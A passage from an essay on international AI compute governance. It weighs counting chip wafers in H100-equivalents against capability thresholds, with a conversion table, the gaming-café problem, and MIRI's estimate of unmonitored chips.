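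An agreement could ignore what such chips are for and count every wafer toward a country's total in proportion to the AI computing it could provide. The next table converts wafers to H100 equivalents by TPP, without allowing for defects.

| Wafer | Packages per wafer | H100-equivalents per package | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 32 | 8.9 | 284 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 63 | 1 | 63 |
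| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 70 | 0.42 | 30 |
| Apple A18 Pro | 608 | 0.018 | 11 |

The maker of a gaming GPU would no longer gain anything by arguing about the chip's purpose, because the wafer would count as 30 H100s under either label. A small design change would also change the count only slightly, whereas under a threshold it can move a chip from controlled to uncontrolled. That is how NVIDIA was able to sell the A800 and the RTX 4090D.

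Counting every chip, however, would make a million A18 Pro phones equal to 17,700 H100s, although the phones are spread among their owners and nobody can train a network on them. An agreement would need a minimum for each package, below which a chip counts as zero. The contact check already provides a suitable one, because it clears chips whose memory and links are too slow to make good use of large arrays. A minimum creates a new incentive to build chips just below it, but chips with so little memory and link bandwidth would be costly to combine.

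Capability counting also flags people who have done nothing wrong. The monitoring threshold of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose corresponds to about 38 RTX 5090s. A gaming café with 40 such cards would exceed that, so the agreement would have to specify whether 40 separate computers on one network count as a cluster. Inspectors would have to spend some of their time checking cafés unless the agreement exempted them, but an exemption would let a violator present a small cluster as a café.

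Counting new wafers also does not address the chips that already exist. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its proposed agreement, including chips hidden beforehand and pooled gaming GPUs, but says that nobody knows the real number. It expects the total to fall as chips wear out. If someone could gather even 10,000 H100-equivalents and run each at 400 trillion operations per second, they would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about three days.
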